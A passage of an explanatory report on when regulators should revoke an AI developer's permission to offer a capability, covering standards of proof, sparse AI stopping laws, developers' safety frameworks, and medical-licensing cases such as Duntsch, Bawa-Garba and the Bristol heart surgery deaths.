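# When an AI Developer Should Lose Permission to Offer a Capability: Standards of Evidence After Repeated Safety Failures

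## What it means to revoke a permission, and what must be proved

Revocation is a public authority's order ending someone's permission to do something the law regulates. Medical boards revoke doctors' licences, transport departments revoke operating permits, and drug regulators withdraw approvals. Authorities now face the same decision about services that artificial intelligence (AI) systems provide, but legislators have written few rules for it. The decision is hard when failures are repeated and the authority must judge how much evidence is enough to revoke.

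In a hypothetical case, a company offers an AI service that renews repeat prescriptions without a doctor reading each request. In six months the service renews 400,000 prescriptions, and four times it renews a drug that reacts dangerously with another the patient already takes. Two patients end up in hospital. After each failure the company changes the software and tells the regulator that it has fixed the problem. The fourth time, it includes test results. The regulator can accept this and let the service run, or it can revoke the company's permission to offer it.

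The company could lose its permission to deploy, which is the legal or practical freedom to offer a capability to users. That freedom may come from a licence or from the absence of a ban. A capability is one kind of thing a system does for users, such as driving a car on its own, editing photographs of people or, in this case, renewing prescriptions. A safety failure is an event in which the capability harmed someone, or broke a safety rule in a way that could have harmed someone. All four renewals therefore count, including the two that hurt nobody. Exposure is the amount of use in which failures could have occurred, here 400,000 renewals. A pattern is a set of failures that together support a conclusion about the operator that no single failure would support. Often that conclusion is incapacity, meaning that the operator cannot provide the capability safely, as distinct from having acted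 in bad faith or made a single mistake.

### What an order targets, and how far it goes

The regulator could direct an order at the capability, the model or the company. An order against the capability stops the renewals but leaves the company free to sell, for example, a tool that answers questions about side effects. An order against the model applies to the trained system itself, which may also run hundreds of harmless products. The US government's June 2026 order concerning Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, was of this kind. An order against the company bars it from a whole line of business.

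Revoking permission for a wider target requires more evidence. Four bad renewals are evidence about renewing prescriptions. To act against the model, the regulator should have some reason to think that the fault lies in the model and would show up in other uses. To act against the company, it needs evidence about how the company behaves, such as whether it hid failures or announced fixes it had not tested. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a still narrower unit, the individual deployment, which consists of a model together with its data, the actions open to it, its human supervision, its shutdown controls and its intended use. This is one author's proposal and no regulator uses it, but the unit suits repeated failures rather well, since the fault may lie in the supervision or the setting rather than the model.

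Orders also differ in severity. A restriction limits where, when, how much or for whom the operator may offer the capability. For example, the regulator might allow renewals only for patients who take a single drug. An interim suspension temporarily stops the operator from offering the capability before the authority has fully decided the facts. Revocation ends the permission, so the operator must earn it again. In remediation, the operator corrects the cause of the failures and proves that the correction worked. Reinstatement restores a suspended or revoked permission, with any conditions the authority attaches.

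### Who must prove it, and how firmly

The party with the burden of proof loses when the evidence leaves the matter in doubt. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US federal agencies act, puts that burden on whoever proposes an order, which in a revocation is normally the regulator. The Act also generally requires an agency to give a licence holder written notice and a chance to show or achieve compliance before it starts proceedings to revoke the licence. It makes exceptions for wilful conduct and for cases where public health or safety requires faster action.

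The burden of proof often shifts over the life of a permission. An applicant for a licence usually has to show that it qualifies, the regulator then has to show why the licence should end, and a former holder who wants it back has to show fitness again. If an AI service never needed a licence, nobody has had to show that it was safe, and the regulator trying to stop it is the first party that has to prove anything.

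A standard of proof is how sure a decision-maker must be before acting. Preponderance of the evidence, the usual civil standard, is met when a fact is more likely than not. Clear and convincing evidence is a higher standard, but lower than the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Courts do not attach a number to clear and convincing evidence, though people who try often estimate about 75 per cent. In *Steadman v. SEC* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that preponderance was enough under the Administrative Procedure Act for the Securities and Exchange Commission to bar a fund manager from the industry. It rejected his argument that the threat to his livelihood called for the higher standard. Legislatures can require more than preponderance, and some US states do before a medical board may revoke a licence.

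"Substantial evidence" is the test a court applies when it reviews an agency's decision, not a further rung on this ladder. The judges look at the whole record, including evidence against the agency's position, and ask whether a reasonable mind could accept the evidence as adequate for the finding, even if they would have found differently themselves. Two regulators could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the company from the same four prescriptions, and courts could uphold both decisions.

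### What has to be proved

None of these standards settles what the regulator must prove. In the prescription case, nobody disputes that the four failures happened, and the regulator could prove them to any standard. The company disputes what they show about the service's safety. It will argue that four errors in 400,000 renewals, or one in 100,000, compares well with human prescribers, that each error had a different cause, and that the last fix works. If the service had handled only 4,000 renewals, the same four errors would be a rate of one in 1,000, and the comparison with human prescribers would look much weaker.

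Whether a regulator can revoke a permission therefore depends partly on what the law requires it to prove. If the statute allows revocation for any violation of a safety rule, the regulator had sufficient grounds after the first bad renewal. If the statute requires proof of incapacity, four failures may not be enough, even if the regulator only has to show that incapacity is more likely than not. A strict standard of proof can be easier to meet than a lenient one when the claim to be proved is much less demanding.

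How the law divides a proposition into elements also affects whether it can be proved. Suppose the law defines a pattern by three elements: the failures share a cause, the operator's fixes did not remove it, and the failure rate exceeds that of human prescribers. If the regulator is 70 per cent sure of each element, each passes the preponderance test. But if the three are independent, the chance that all are true is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent, so the pattern probably does not exist. Courts ordinarily test elements one at a time, so a drafter can make revocation easier or harder by dividing the elements differently, without changing the standard of proof. The law therefore needs to define "pattern" as well as set that standard.

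### Acting too late and acting on too little

If a regulator leaves an unsafe operator in business, more people get hurt. If it stops an operator that was safe or had already fixed the fault, users lose a service and the firm may not survive. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law halts dangerous systems, describes an example of each mistake.

Flight-control software contributed to two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019. The model kept flying for the more than four months between them. After the second crash, China grounded it on 11 March, the European regulator on 12 March and the US Federal Aviation Administration on 13 March, the last of the main aviation authorities to do so.

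The opposite complaint arose in 2010, when the US Department of the Interior halted deepwater drilling for six months after the Deepwater Horizon blowout. A district court blocked the order because the department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed, without judging them individually. The ruling faulted the department's reasoning but did not prove that the danger was imaginary, and the department replaced the moratorium with another to the same effect. The halt had economic costs. Perez reports that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, deepwater permits fell sharply and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

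A little arithmetic shows why no threshold avoids both errors. Let *p* be the probability that the operator cannot offer the capability safely, *L* the cost of leaving an unsafe operator in place, and *W* the cost of wrongly stopping a safe one. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *W*, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Stopping is the cheaper choice when

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *L*).

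If a wrongful revocation and a late one do equal harm, the threshold for revoking is 50 per cent, the preponderance standard. If a wrongful revocation does three times as much harm as a late one, the threshold is 75 per cent, roughly clear and convincing evidence. If a late revocation does nine times as much harm as a wrongful one, because the failures kill people and a stop only inconveniences them, the regulator should act at 10 per cent.

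If ten operators each have a 60 per cent chance of being unsafe, a regulator applying a preponderance standard stops all ten, though on average four of them are safe. If the threshold rises to 75 per cent, the regulator stops none, and on average six unsafe operators carry on. Only better evidence, such as incident reports, exposure figures and independent tests of the fix, would let the regulator distinguish the safe operators from the unsafe ones and reduce both kinds of error.

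### Why an interim order can rest on less

A temporary stop needs weaker proof under the same inequality. If the authority can lift the order in a few weeks, *W* is small, so the threshold is lower. When failures are frequent or deadly, *L* is large even over those few weeks, and the threshold drops further.

US constitutional law reaches a similar conclusion. Since *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts have decided how much process a person is due by weighing the private interest at stake, the risk of error and the value of extra safeguards against it, and the government's interest. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a harness-racing trainer without a hearing after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. The Supreme Court accepted that the state could suspend him on probable cause, a much lower standard than a preponderance of the evidence, but ruled for him because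 New York law did not assure him a prompt hearing afterwards. The state could suspend him on weak evidence only if it would soon have to produce stronger evidence or lift the suspension.

The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the 737 MAX on preliminary evidence, before anyone had established the cause of the crashes, and set no date for the aircraft's return. It lifted the order in November 2020, about twenty months later, after specifying the repairs each aircraft needed before flying again. Two crashes within five months probably justified the wait. But for a young company with one product, a twenty-month suspension would be hard to distinguish from revocation, and the thin evidence that justified the first week would no longer be enough.

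### How little AI law there is

Perez surveyed forty instruments mainly meant to govern AI: statutes and regulations from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, along with international agreements, technical standards and company policies. Seven contain a binding requirement about stopping. They are the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two South Korean framework acts and Vietnam's AI law. None fully specifies when operation may resume, how several parties should coordinate a stop, or what records they must keep. Many of the provisions also let the regulated firm judge whether the trigger for stopping has occurred.

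The survey leaves out laws on older activities that AI has entered, such as vehicle codes, so it misses the permits under which driverless cars operate. Those permits are among the clearest revocable permissions in AI, so the gap is somewhat narrower than seven in forty suggests. It still looks wide for general AI services. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027, but Perez finds that neither law authorizes anyone to interrupt the model that caused an incident. Many governments do not even receive such reports. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for controlling deployment, or for reporting incidents and near misses.

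New York's proposed *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act* (A3356) would create a full licensing scheme. A company would need a licence to operate a "high-risk" AI system and a supplemental licence for each further system it develops. The state could revoke a licence after giving notice, normally at least fifteen days, and holding a hearing at which the operator could bring a lawyer and cross-examine witnesses. The decision would have to rest on a preponderance of the evidence. Where there is a substantial risk of public harm, the secretary of state could suspend a licence without a hearing for up to thirty days, pending an investigation.

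The bill is careful about procedure but less so about the grounds for revocation, which include any violation of the article, any failure to meet reporting requirements and any failure to comply with a demand of the secretary. It sets no minimum number of failures and takes no account of exposure. One late report, proved by a preponderance of the evidence, would be legally sufficient, and the secretary would decide whether four bad prescriptions deserve a harsher response than one. The standard for reinstatement is almost as open. The secretary may restore a suspended licence, or issue a new one after revocation, if no fact then exists that "clearly would have warranted" refusing it, and the bill prescribes no test that a repaired system must pass.

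### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez studied what happens in practice using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms that a non-profit group maintains. He set aside 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop his coding rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently coded the other 1,400, and he resolved their disagreements by a procedure he had fixed beforehand. After he removed cases in which AI was incidental to the harm, 1,213 remained. In 972 of them, about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. Of the 241 stops, companies and other private institutions made 76, agencies or executives ordered 58, and courts ordered 41. Another 34 were cut-offs by platforms and cloud providers, and 32 were automatic technical cut-offs.

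The 80 per cent figure should be read with care because Perez did not count a withdrawal after a completed harm as a stop, and a revocation is such a withdrawal. For example, when a security robot ran into a small child at a Californian shopping mall in 2016, the mall docked its robots within days, but Perez recorded the incident as "no stop". He also counted each incident separately, so the study cannot show how often an operator with several failures kept its permission. The database includes only what people reported, and they seldom report quiet successes.

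In 632 of the 972 unstopped cases, Perez judged that a stop was possible but that the means or the authority for it did not exist. Legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 of these and technology in 126. The legal count is high partly because a coding rule classed deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as legal gaps; Claude cited the rule in 331 of the 506 cases. For physical harms, most gaps were technical (51, against 13 legal). The two models agreed on what stopped a system in 80 per cent of cases, but in only 60 per cent on whether a stop had been feasible. When Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed, he changed five. The finding that most recorded harms continued uninterrupted seems safe, but the split between legal and technical causes is much less certain.

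### What developers have promised

Where the law sets no rule, developers' own promises might supply one. Most leading developers publish a frontier safety framework, a policy for finding and managing catastrophic risks from their models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent and the highest was 34 per cent. For decisions as serious as pausing development, most companies wrote that they "may consider" acting or would act "as appropriate", and often left unclear who would make the final decision. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Without such a definition, an outsider cannot tell when a pause is due or whether a company has broken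 its promise. The scores measure what companies wrote, which may be better or worse than what they do.

Several developers have since revised their frameworks, and Perez read versions in force in 2026. In two of three scenarios about its competitors, Anthropic commits to "delay AI development and deployment as needed". Google DeepMind commits to withholding a model if it judges before release that the remaining risk is unacceptable. OpenAI names a specific trigger. It will halt further development when a model reaches a capability level it calls Critical, until it has specified adequate safeguards. A record of failures in use would not trigger this halt, which depends on what the model could do. None of the three companies provides for halting a model already running, and four dangerous prescriptions would fall far short of any of these thresholds.

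OpenAI applied its rule in August 2026, when it reported that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments, but it continued developing the model.

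## Medical boards: the Duntsch and Bawa-Garba cases

For more than a century, state medical boards in the United States have decided when repeated failures should end a doctor's licence. Some patients do badly whoever treats them, so a board has to judge whether a few bad results mean that the doctor is unsafe. Two cases went wrong in opposite directions. In Texas, the neurosurgeon Christopher Duntsch kept his licence for almost eighteen months after a colleague first told him he was dangerous. In England, the High Court ordered a trainee paediatrician, Hadiza Bawa-Garba, off the medical register over the death of one child, and the Court of Appeal reversed the order.

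### What the Texas board knew

Duntsch began operating in 2011 at Baylor Regional Medical Center of Plano, near Dallas. Much of the record comes from his later criminal trial, summarised in the state appeal court's opinion, *Christopher Daniel Duntsch v. The State of Texas* (Justice Lang, 2018). On 30 December 2011 a vascular surgeon assisting him halted an operation because of heavy bleeding, told him he was "incredibly dangerous" and cancelled three more operations they had scheduled together. That patient now has a limp and is incontinent. The next patient, whose surgery was on 11 January 2012, cannot walk without a brace and a cane. On 2 February Duntsch operated on a childhood friend, who woke unable to move his arms or legs.

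Baylor's peer-review committee asked Duntsch to stop scheduling operations for two weeks and to take a drug test, which was negative. About three weeks later, before an outside review of the paralysis case was finished, it let him return but asked him to keep to minor procedures. His next patient, on 12 March, bled to death after a common disc operation. An expert witness put its mortality rate below one in 10,000. Baylor's executive committee found Duntsch at fault in both the paralysis and the death and refused to let him operate again. He resigned on 20 April with a letter that mentioned no problems.

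Dallas Medical Center then gave him temporary privileges, the right to operate there while it checked his references. On 24 July he operated on a woman, who suffered a stroke and later died. The next morning, while she was unresponsive, he started a non-urgent operation on Mary Efurd. He cut away one of Efurd's nerve roots and left a device in muscle beside her spine. The hospital ended his privileges on 27 July.

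The table lists these events alongside the information the Texas Medical Board had received. Its sources for the later events are ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, and the Texas Observer's *Anatomy of a Tragedy* (2013).

| Date | Event | What the board had |
|---|---|---|
| December 2011 to March 2012 | Three Baylor patients suffer lasting injuries and a fourth dies | Nothing |
| April 2012 | Duntsch resigns from Baylor | Nothing from Baylor |
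| July 2012 | One patient dies and another suffers permanent nerve damage at Dallas Medical Center | Soon afterwards, reports of both cases and a surgeon's warning about Baylor |
| December 2012 | A patient at an outpatient surgery centre suffers damage to her vocal cords and an artery | An open investigation |
| January 2013 | A patient wakes paralysed from the waist down, according to the patient's lawyer | An open investigation and repeated calls from other surgeons |
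| June 2013 | Duntsch abandons an operation and leaves a sponge in the patient's neck | A five-page letter from one of those surgeons, dated 23 June |
| 26 June 2013 | The board suspends his licence | Findings on four patients |
| 6 December 2013 | Duntsch agrees to revocation | Findings on six patients |

The two accounts differ on the first complaint. The Texas Observer says a doctor who had seen Duntsch's errors at Baylor made it in June 2012. ProPublica says it came after the July operations, from a Dallas doctor who sat on the board. In both accounts, the board had heard of two deaths and a paralysis by the autumn of 2012 and took most of another year to act. The Texas Observer counts five patients who were seriously injured and one who died between the first complaint and the suspension.

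### What the board said it needed

Irvin Zeitler, who headed the board, told ProPublica that complications are not uncommon in neurosurgery, and that a surgeon fresh from training seemed very unlikely to be so unskilled. To suspend a licence, he said, "there has to be a pattern of patient injury", and the board took until June 2013 to establish one. In January 2013, Robert Henderson, the surgeon who had repaired the damage to Efurd's spine, recorded a call with the board's investigator. She told him that "sometimes we know that someone's bad", but that gathering enough evidence for a hearing took time.

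The procedure was also slow. The Texas Observer reports that the board could open most cases only after a written complaint, had 45 days to screen it, and then had to find two volunteer doctors in the same specialty to review the hospital records. Cases took nine months on average. Meanwhile, the doctor could go on practising, and the law kept the investigation secret from patients.

The rule on emergency suspensions does not seem to contain Zeitler's requirement of a pattern. Under the Texas Occupations Code's *Temporary Suspension or Restriction of License*, a panel of three board members decides whether a doctor's continued practice would be a "continuing threat to the public welfare". The Texas Administrative Code's *Charge of the Disciplinary Panel*, in its 2024 version, defines that threat as a real danger to patients that is not "merely abstract, hypothetical or remote" and is based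 on what the doctor actually did. The panel must consider similar past conduct, but the text does not require a pattern. If the rule was much the same in 2013, the board was demanding more than the law required.

A high standard of proof does not explain the delay either. In *Granek v. Texas State Board of Medical Examiners* (2005), a Texas appeal court had accepted preponderance of the evidence as the standard for the board's disciplinary cases. A board spokesperson nonetheless blamed "a high bar of evidence" in the law and said lowering it was up to the legislature.

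When the board suspended Duntsch, its evidence was not much better than it had been the previous summer. CBS News' *Plano Doctor Suspended After Two Patient Deaths* reported that the suspension was based on four patients treated between January 2012 and June 2013. Two of them had died by the end of July 2012. In the order, the board also found Duntsch impaired by drugs or alcohol, according to the Dallas Observer's *Authorities Say a Plano Neurosurgeon Killed, Paralyzed and Left Sponges Inside Patients*. But the board based the revocation in December on substandard care of six patients, according to the Texas Medical Board's *TMB disciplines 29 physicians at December meeting, adopts rule changes* (2013). Duntsch agreed to the revocation in place of further proceedings, so the board never had to prove its case at a full hearing.

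### How the hospitals kept the cases apart

The board had a good excuse for not acting in the first months, because nobody had told it about Duntsch. Hospitals and insurers must report certain disciplinary actions and all malpractice payments to the US government's National Practitioner Data Bank, and hospitals must check it before they let a doctor operate. ProPublica reports that Baylor had no duty to report Duntsch to the data bank because he had left voluntarily and his leave had lasted less than 31 days. Baylor's executive committee had recommended telling the medical board, but ProPublica found that the hospital did not. Allan Shulkin, the Dallas doctor on the board, said he would have expected a suspension "within days" of a proper report.

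Dallas Medical Center's chief executive testified that Baylor had given Duntsch "a clean slate". On 31 August, in reply to a later request from the hospital, Baylor wrote that Duntsch's care of two patients had fallen below standard. By then he had operated on three people at Dallas Medical Center. ProPublica found that Dallas Medical Center, too, let him resign and made no report to the data bank. A third hospital had refused him privileges because of his record at Baylor, but its report is dated January 2013, six months after the refusal.

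Baylor and Dallas Medical Center each stopped Duntsch from operating within weeks of a patient's death. Each acted after two serious cases, because its staff could read the operating notes, question the nurses and look at the X-rays. The medical board had the power to stop him everywhere but at first lacked those records, and each new hospital began without the evidence from the last. The state later fined Baylor $100,000 for failing to report him, but withdrew the fine a year afterwards without explanation.

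*Protecting Patients from Physicians Who Inflict Harm* (Pendo, McIntosh and colleagues, 2021) offers model laws that include penalties for hospitals that fail to report. Reporting would probably have saved some of Duntsch's patients, but one of the paper's examples shows it may not be enough. In 1984 Virginia's board found that the gynaecologist Javaid Perwaiz had performed more than a dozen unnecessary hysterectomies. It censured him for poor record-keeping and a lack of judgement, but let him keep practising. Patients complained again in 1991 and 2012, and he was still operating when prosecutors charged him in 2019.

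### The missing total

A jury convicted Duntsch in 2017 of knowingly or intentionally injuring Efurd and sentenced him to life in prison. The prosecutors had seen a pattern, but the Texas prosecutors' association TDCAA (2017) reports that no offence in the state's penal code covered a surgeon's course of conduct. The prosecutors therefore charged him over Efurd's operation and used his earlier operations to show what he knew when he began hers.

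The trial court admitted that evidence partly under the doctrine of chances, the principle that very unusual events are unlikely to keep happening by accident. Even the defence's expert agreed that so many extremely rare complications in so short a time would be highly unusual, but he twice pointed out that he did not know the "denominator", the number of patients Duntsch had treated. Justice Schenck (2018), dissenting in the appeal, also argued that the state had shown five earlier complications among an unknown number of patients and had never tried to quantify the risk to Efurd. Lang and the third judge held that the state did not need to quantify that risk.

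The majority had the stronger argument about Duntsch's incompetence, as distinct from what he knew. A nurse practitioner who worked for him until about May 2012 testified that she took part in ten to twenty of his operations. If those were nearly all of them, at least one in five of his Baylor patients died or suffered a lasting injury, and no plausible total would make that many bad outcomes normal for low-risk surgery. ProPublica later counted 37 patients in about two years, 33 of whom suffered injuries during or after their operations. The total number of cases matters much more when the bad outcome is common even with good care, and an authority then needs a statistical test for excess deaths. Complications like Duntsch's are normally so rare that a rough upper limit on his caseload was enough.

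### Two lesser acts or one grave one

California defines repeated failure much more exactly than Zeitler did. Section 2234 of the state's Business and Professions Code, which FindLaw reproduces, lists gross negligence, repeated negligent acts and incompetence as separate kinds of unprofessional conduct, any one of which is enough for discipline.

Gross negligence is an extreme departure from the ordinary standard of care, and one instance is enough. Leaving a spinal implant in muscle after several people in the room have said it is in the wrong place would very likely qualify. The section requires at least two acts or omissions for ordinary negligence. Most competent doctors make a mistake at some point, so one lapse is weak evidence about the doctor who made it. A second lapse makes bad luck a less likely explanation. There is less need to wait for a second instance when the first is an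 extreme departure.

The section also bars counting one mistake twice. A doctor who negligently makes a wrong diagnosis and then correctly treats the patient for that diagnosis has committed one negligent act. If later events should have made the doctor reconsider, failing to do so is a second act. Applied to software, the same rule would prevent the four bad renewals in the prescription service described earlier from counting as four independent errors if one faulty table of drug interactions caused them all. But the company learned of each failure before the next, so each inadequate correction would be a separate negligent act.

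Incompetence means lacking the ability or qualification to do the work, however hard the doctor tries. A skilled surgeon in a hurry may be negligent without being incompetent. A board should respond differently to the two, since a warning might cure carelessness but cannot supply missing skill. Evidence of incompetence can also come from training records. Dallas prosecutors gathered records showing that Duntsch had done fewer than 100 operations by the end of his training, while ProPublica reports that a neurosurgery resident usually does about 1,000. A board could have obtained those records without waiting for another injury. California's board can also order a competency examination when it has reasonable cause to think that a doctor is unsafe, and one incident of gross negligence can supply that cause.

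Two negligent acts is a low threshold for a pattern, because the section does not account for exposure. The board normally has to bring its charge within seven years of the act, which partly offsets this. More important, meeting the definition allows the board to discipline a doctor but does not require it to revoke the license. California's disciplinary guidelines for these cases range from five years' probation to revocation, so the board considers how bad the record is when it chooses the sanction.

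### California's higher standard of proof

The board must meet a higher standard of proof for those acts than most others would. In *Ettinger v. Board of Medical Quality Assurance* (1982), a state appeal court required "clear and convincing proof to a reasonable certainty", as quoted in an analysis of the California Legislature's *SB 815*. The court reasoned that it would be odd to give doctors less protection than lawyers and estate agents already had.

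The Medical Board of California (2026) reports that 52 of the 67 US medical boards use preponderance of the evidence for some or all violations. It says California's higher standard makes its cases harder, slower and more expensive, and in 2022 it asked the legislature to change the standard. Legislators removed that change from the 2023 bill, according to the campaign group Consumer Watchdog. Pendo and colleagues also recommend preponderance.

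The difference matters most when experts disagree about whether a doctor's care was negligent. A tribunal that finds the board's expert somewhat more persuasive must decide for the board under preponderance and for the doctor under *Ettinger*. The choice of standard would hardly have mattered for the worst of Duntsch's operations, because surgeons who reviewed those operations had never seen anything like them. California's definition of a pattern is easy to meet, but its standard of proof is demanding. The Texas board had a more lenient standard of proof but still waited for a pattern that it had not defined.

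California's emergency test resembles the weighing of harms described in the previous section. A judge may suspend a doctor before the full hearing if the board will probably win its case and the likely injury to the public from waiting outweighs the likely injury to the doctor from suspension. The board must then file formal charges within 30 days, or the order lapses. By August 2012, Duntsch's case would probably have met both conditions. Each further month put more patients at risk, while a mistaken suspension would have cost him some income until the hearing.

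### One death in Leicester

Bawa-Garba's case shows why a board might hesitate. On 18 February 2011, six-year-old Jack Adcock came to Leicester Royal Infirmary with vomiting, diarrhoea and difficulty breathing. Bawa-Garba, a trainee who had recently returned from maternity leave, first treated him for gastroenteritis and did not recognise that he had sepsis. He died that evening. She briefly stopped the attempt to resuscitate him because she mistook him for another child, though this did not contribute to his death.

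Other things had also gone wrong at the hospital. The consultant in charge was away until the afternoon, a computer fault delayed the blood results for hours, and the unit was short-staffed. A jury nevertheless convicted her of gross negligence manslaughter in November 2015, and the judge gave her a two-year suspended sentence.

In June 2017 a medical practitioners tribunal, the independent panel that hears cases against British doctors, suspended Bawa-Garba for twelve months. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors and had asked for her removal from the register, appealed. In January 2018 the High Court agreed with the GMC that the tribunal had used the hospital's failings to play down a personal fault that the jury had already found exceptionally bad, and it ordered her removal.

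In August 2018, the Court of Appeal restored the suspension in *Bawa-Garba v General Medical Council*. It reasoned that the jury had decided whether she was guilty on the facts of one day, while the tribunal had to decide what protecting the public required from then on. For that purpose, the tribunal could consider the conditions she had worked in. The court also held that there was no presumption that a manslaughter conviction must end a doctor's career. Because the tribunal had weighed many factors, an appeal court should interfere only if the tribunal had made an error of principle or reached a result outside the range of reasonable decisions.

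Bawa-Garba had ranked in the top third of her training group, and nobody had raised concerns about her clinical work before Jack's death or in the years she continued to work at the hospital afterwards. The tribunal concluded that she was no more likely to fail so badly in future than any other reasonably competent doctor. A regulator that looked only at the death would have missed this evidence. The GMC had argued from public confidence in the profession, which is a separate concern from her future safety. The court accepted that public confidence mattered but found that a suspension was enough to maintain it.

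### Whether the doctor is unsafe now

British law requires a tribunal to decide the facts first, on the balance of probabilities (the preponderance standard). The tribunal then decides whether the doctor's fitness to practise is impaired at the date of the hearing, and normally considers a sanction only if it is. In *Cohen v General Medical Council* (2008), the High Court held that a tribunal must consider whether the fault is easy to remedy, whether the doctor has remedied it, and whether it is highly unlikely to recur. A tribunal can still find impairment for the sake of public confidence when the doctor poses little danger, as it did with Bawa-Garba.

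Under British law, one ground for finding a doctor's fitness to practise impaired is deficient professional performance. The High Court held in *Calhaem v General Medical Council* (2007) that proving this normally requires "a fair sample" of the doctor's work, so a single negligent act will rarely be enough unless it is very serious. California's rule on repeated negligent acts does not require a fair sample.

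Tribunals look for remediation and for insight, meaning that the doctor understands what went wrong. Both are hard to judge, and Duntsch admitted a mistake without changing how he operated. After the first Baylor operation, he conceded that a misplaced device was where the other surgeon had said it was, and that he should have taken an X-ray. Seven months later, he was looking at X-rays of Efurd's spine when several people told him that the device was in the wrong place, and he insisted that he could see it was not.

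Tribunals can also make the opposite mistake and punish doctors for defending themselves. In *Towuaghantse v General Medical Council* (2021), the High Court criticised a tribunal for treating a surgeon's denial of the allegations as a lack of insight. A change in the doctor's work that someone else can check is safer evidence. Bawa-Garba had several years of such evidence, although the tribunal had not heard from her directly and could not say that her insight was complete. A later panel let her return under supervision in 2019, and another lifted the restrictions in 2021.

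### Whether past failures predict new ones

Both approaches assume that a doctor's record helps a board predict future problems. Studdert, Bismark and colleagues (2016), in *Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims*, tested this using National Practitioner Data Bank reports of 66,426 payments to patients, made on behalf of 54,099 doctors between 2005 and 2014. About 1 per cent of all US doctors had two or more paid claims, and they accounted for 32 per cent of the payments.

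The researchers then followed doctors from one paid claim to the next, adjusting for differences such as specialty. The risk of another claim rose with each one. Doctors with three paid claims were about three times as likely to have another as doctors with only one, and 24 per cent of them had another within two years. Neurosurgeons had about four times the risk of psychiatrists, so a doctor can be compared fairly only with colleagues who do similar work.

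That is good evidence for looking closely at a doctor with three claims, but rather poor evidence for revocation. If a board revoked the licence of every such doctor, about three in four of them would otherwise have had no further paid claim in the next two years. Some of those would still have harmed patients, because most injured patients never sue. But some of the original claims will not have involved negligence, since insurers also settle doubtful cases. The data bank also does not record how many patients each doctor treated, so part of the difference in claims between doctors may reflect workload.

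Claims also arrive late. When the Texas Observer published its account in September 2013, only two of Duntsch's patients or their families had sued him, and both patients had gone to him in July 2012. A rule requiring three payments before the board could act would almost certainly have left him operating that summer.

### Probation and supervised practice

Boards have many options short of revocation. A doctor on probation keeps working under conditions. California's board often orders revocation but puts the order on hold as long as the doctor complies. Conditions can include retraining, bans on certain procedures or on working alone, and a monitor who reviews patient records. The Texas board issued eight orders over poor care at the meeting where it accepted Duntsch's revocation. All eight required further training, and three required another doctor to monitor the practice.

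Probation can also lower the standard of proof a board must meet later. A Californian appeal court held that a preponderance of the evidence was enough to revoke the licence of a dentist who had relapsed into addiction while on probation. The law firm Nossaman's *Court of Appeal Chips Away at Constitutional Rights of Professional Licensees* criticises the decision. However, the dentist had agreed to the conditions of his probation, and breaking a clear condition is easier to prove than falling below a standard of care.

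Some doctors break orders restricting their practice. In August 2023 the Texas Medical Board (2023) suspended one without notice for violating a 2022 order barring him from plastic and cosmetic surgery. Two months earlier the board had suspended another, whose substance use disorder had already led to an order in 2018. Such orders protect patients only if someone checks compliance and if the restrictions address the doctor's problem. Baylor's request that Duntsch keep to minor procedures met neither requirement. According to the Texas Observer, the hospital put nobody in the operating room to supervise him. His trouble was with basic technique, which minor procedures also require.

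Evidence on whether retraining works is thin. Price, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising the Delivery of Remediation Programmes for Doctors*, reviewed research on such programmes and found that they depend heavily on giving doctors insight and a motive to change. They set out to explain how the programmes work and did not estimate how many doctors become safe.

The best figures concern addiction. *Five Year Outcomes in a Cohort Study of Physicians Treated for Substance Use Disorders in the United States* (McLellan, Skipper and colleagues, 2008) followed 802 doctors in 16 state programmes. Of these, 647 completed treatment and returned to work under monitoring, and urine tests over five years detected drug or alcohol use in 19 per cent of those 647. After five years, 79 per cent of the original 802 were licensed and working. The study had no comparison group, and doctors who stood to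 lose their careers had unusually strong reasons to stay sober. Urine tests could also reveal a relapse before a patient came to harm, but boards have no equally simple test of a surgeon's technique.

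## How many failures make a pattern: the Bristol heart surgery deaths

Heart surgery on babies is harder to judge than Duntsch's operations were, because many babies die even when the surgeons are good. In the late 1980s, about one in five children under one died after open-heart surgery in the UK. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary (BRI), in south-west England, it was closer to one in three. The hospital kept operating on children this young until 1995. Statisticians have since worked out when the deaths should have raised an alarm, and their method works for any service if someone counts its failures and how much it is used.

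### What the figures showed

The surgeons had much of the evidence. The BRI Inquiry's *The Expression of Concerns by Individuals and Reaction to Those Concerns* reproduces part of a table they drew up in 1991. Between 1984 and 1989, 32.2 per cent of children under one died after open-heart surgery at Bristol, against 21.2 per cent in the national register. In 1990 Bristol's rate fell to 12.8 per cent, below the national 15.8 per cent. In 1991 it rose again to 30 per cent.

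The clinicians did so few of these operations that one year's figures might mean little. They knew this and pooled several years, but they still took what the BRI Inquiry's *Final Report* (2001) calls "false comfort" from the 1990 figures. The inquiry estimated that between 1991 and 1995, 30 to 35 more children under one died at Bristol than would have died at a typical English unit. Some clinicians blamed the difference on sicker patients, but the inquiry's experts ruled that out.

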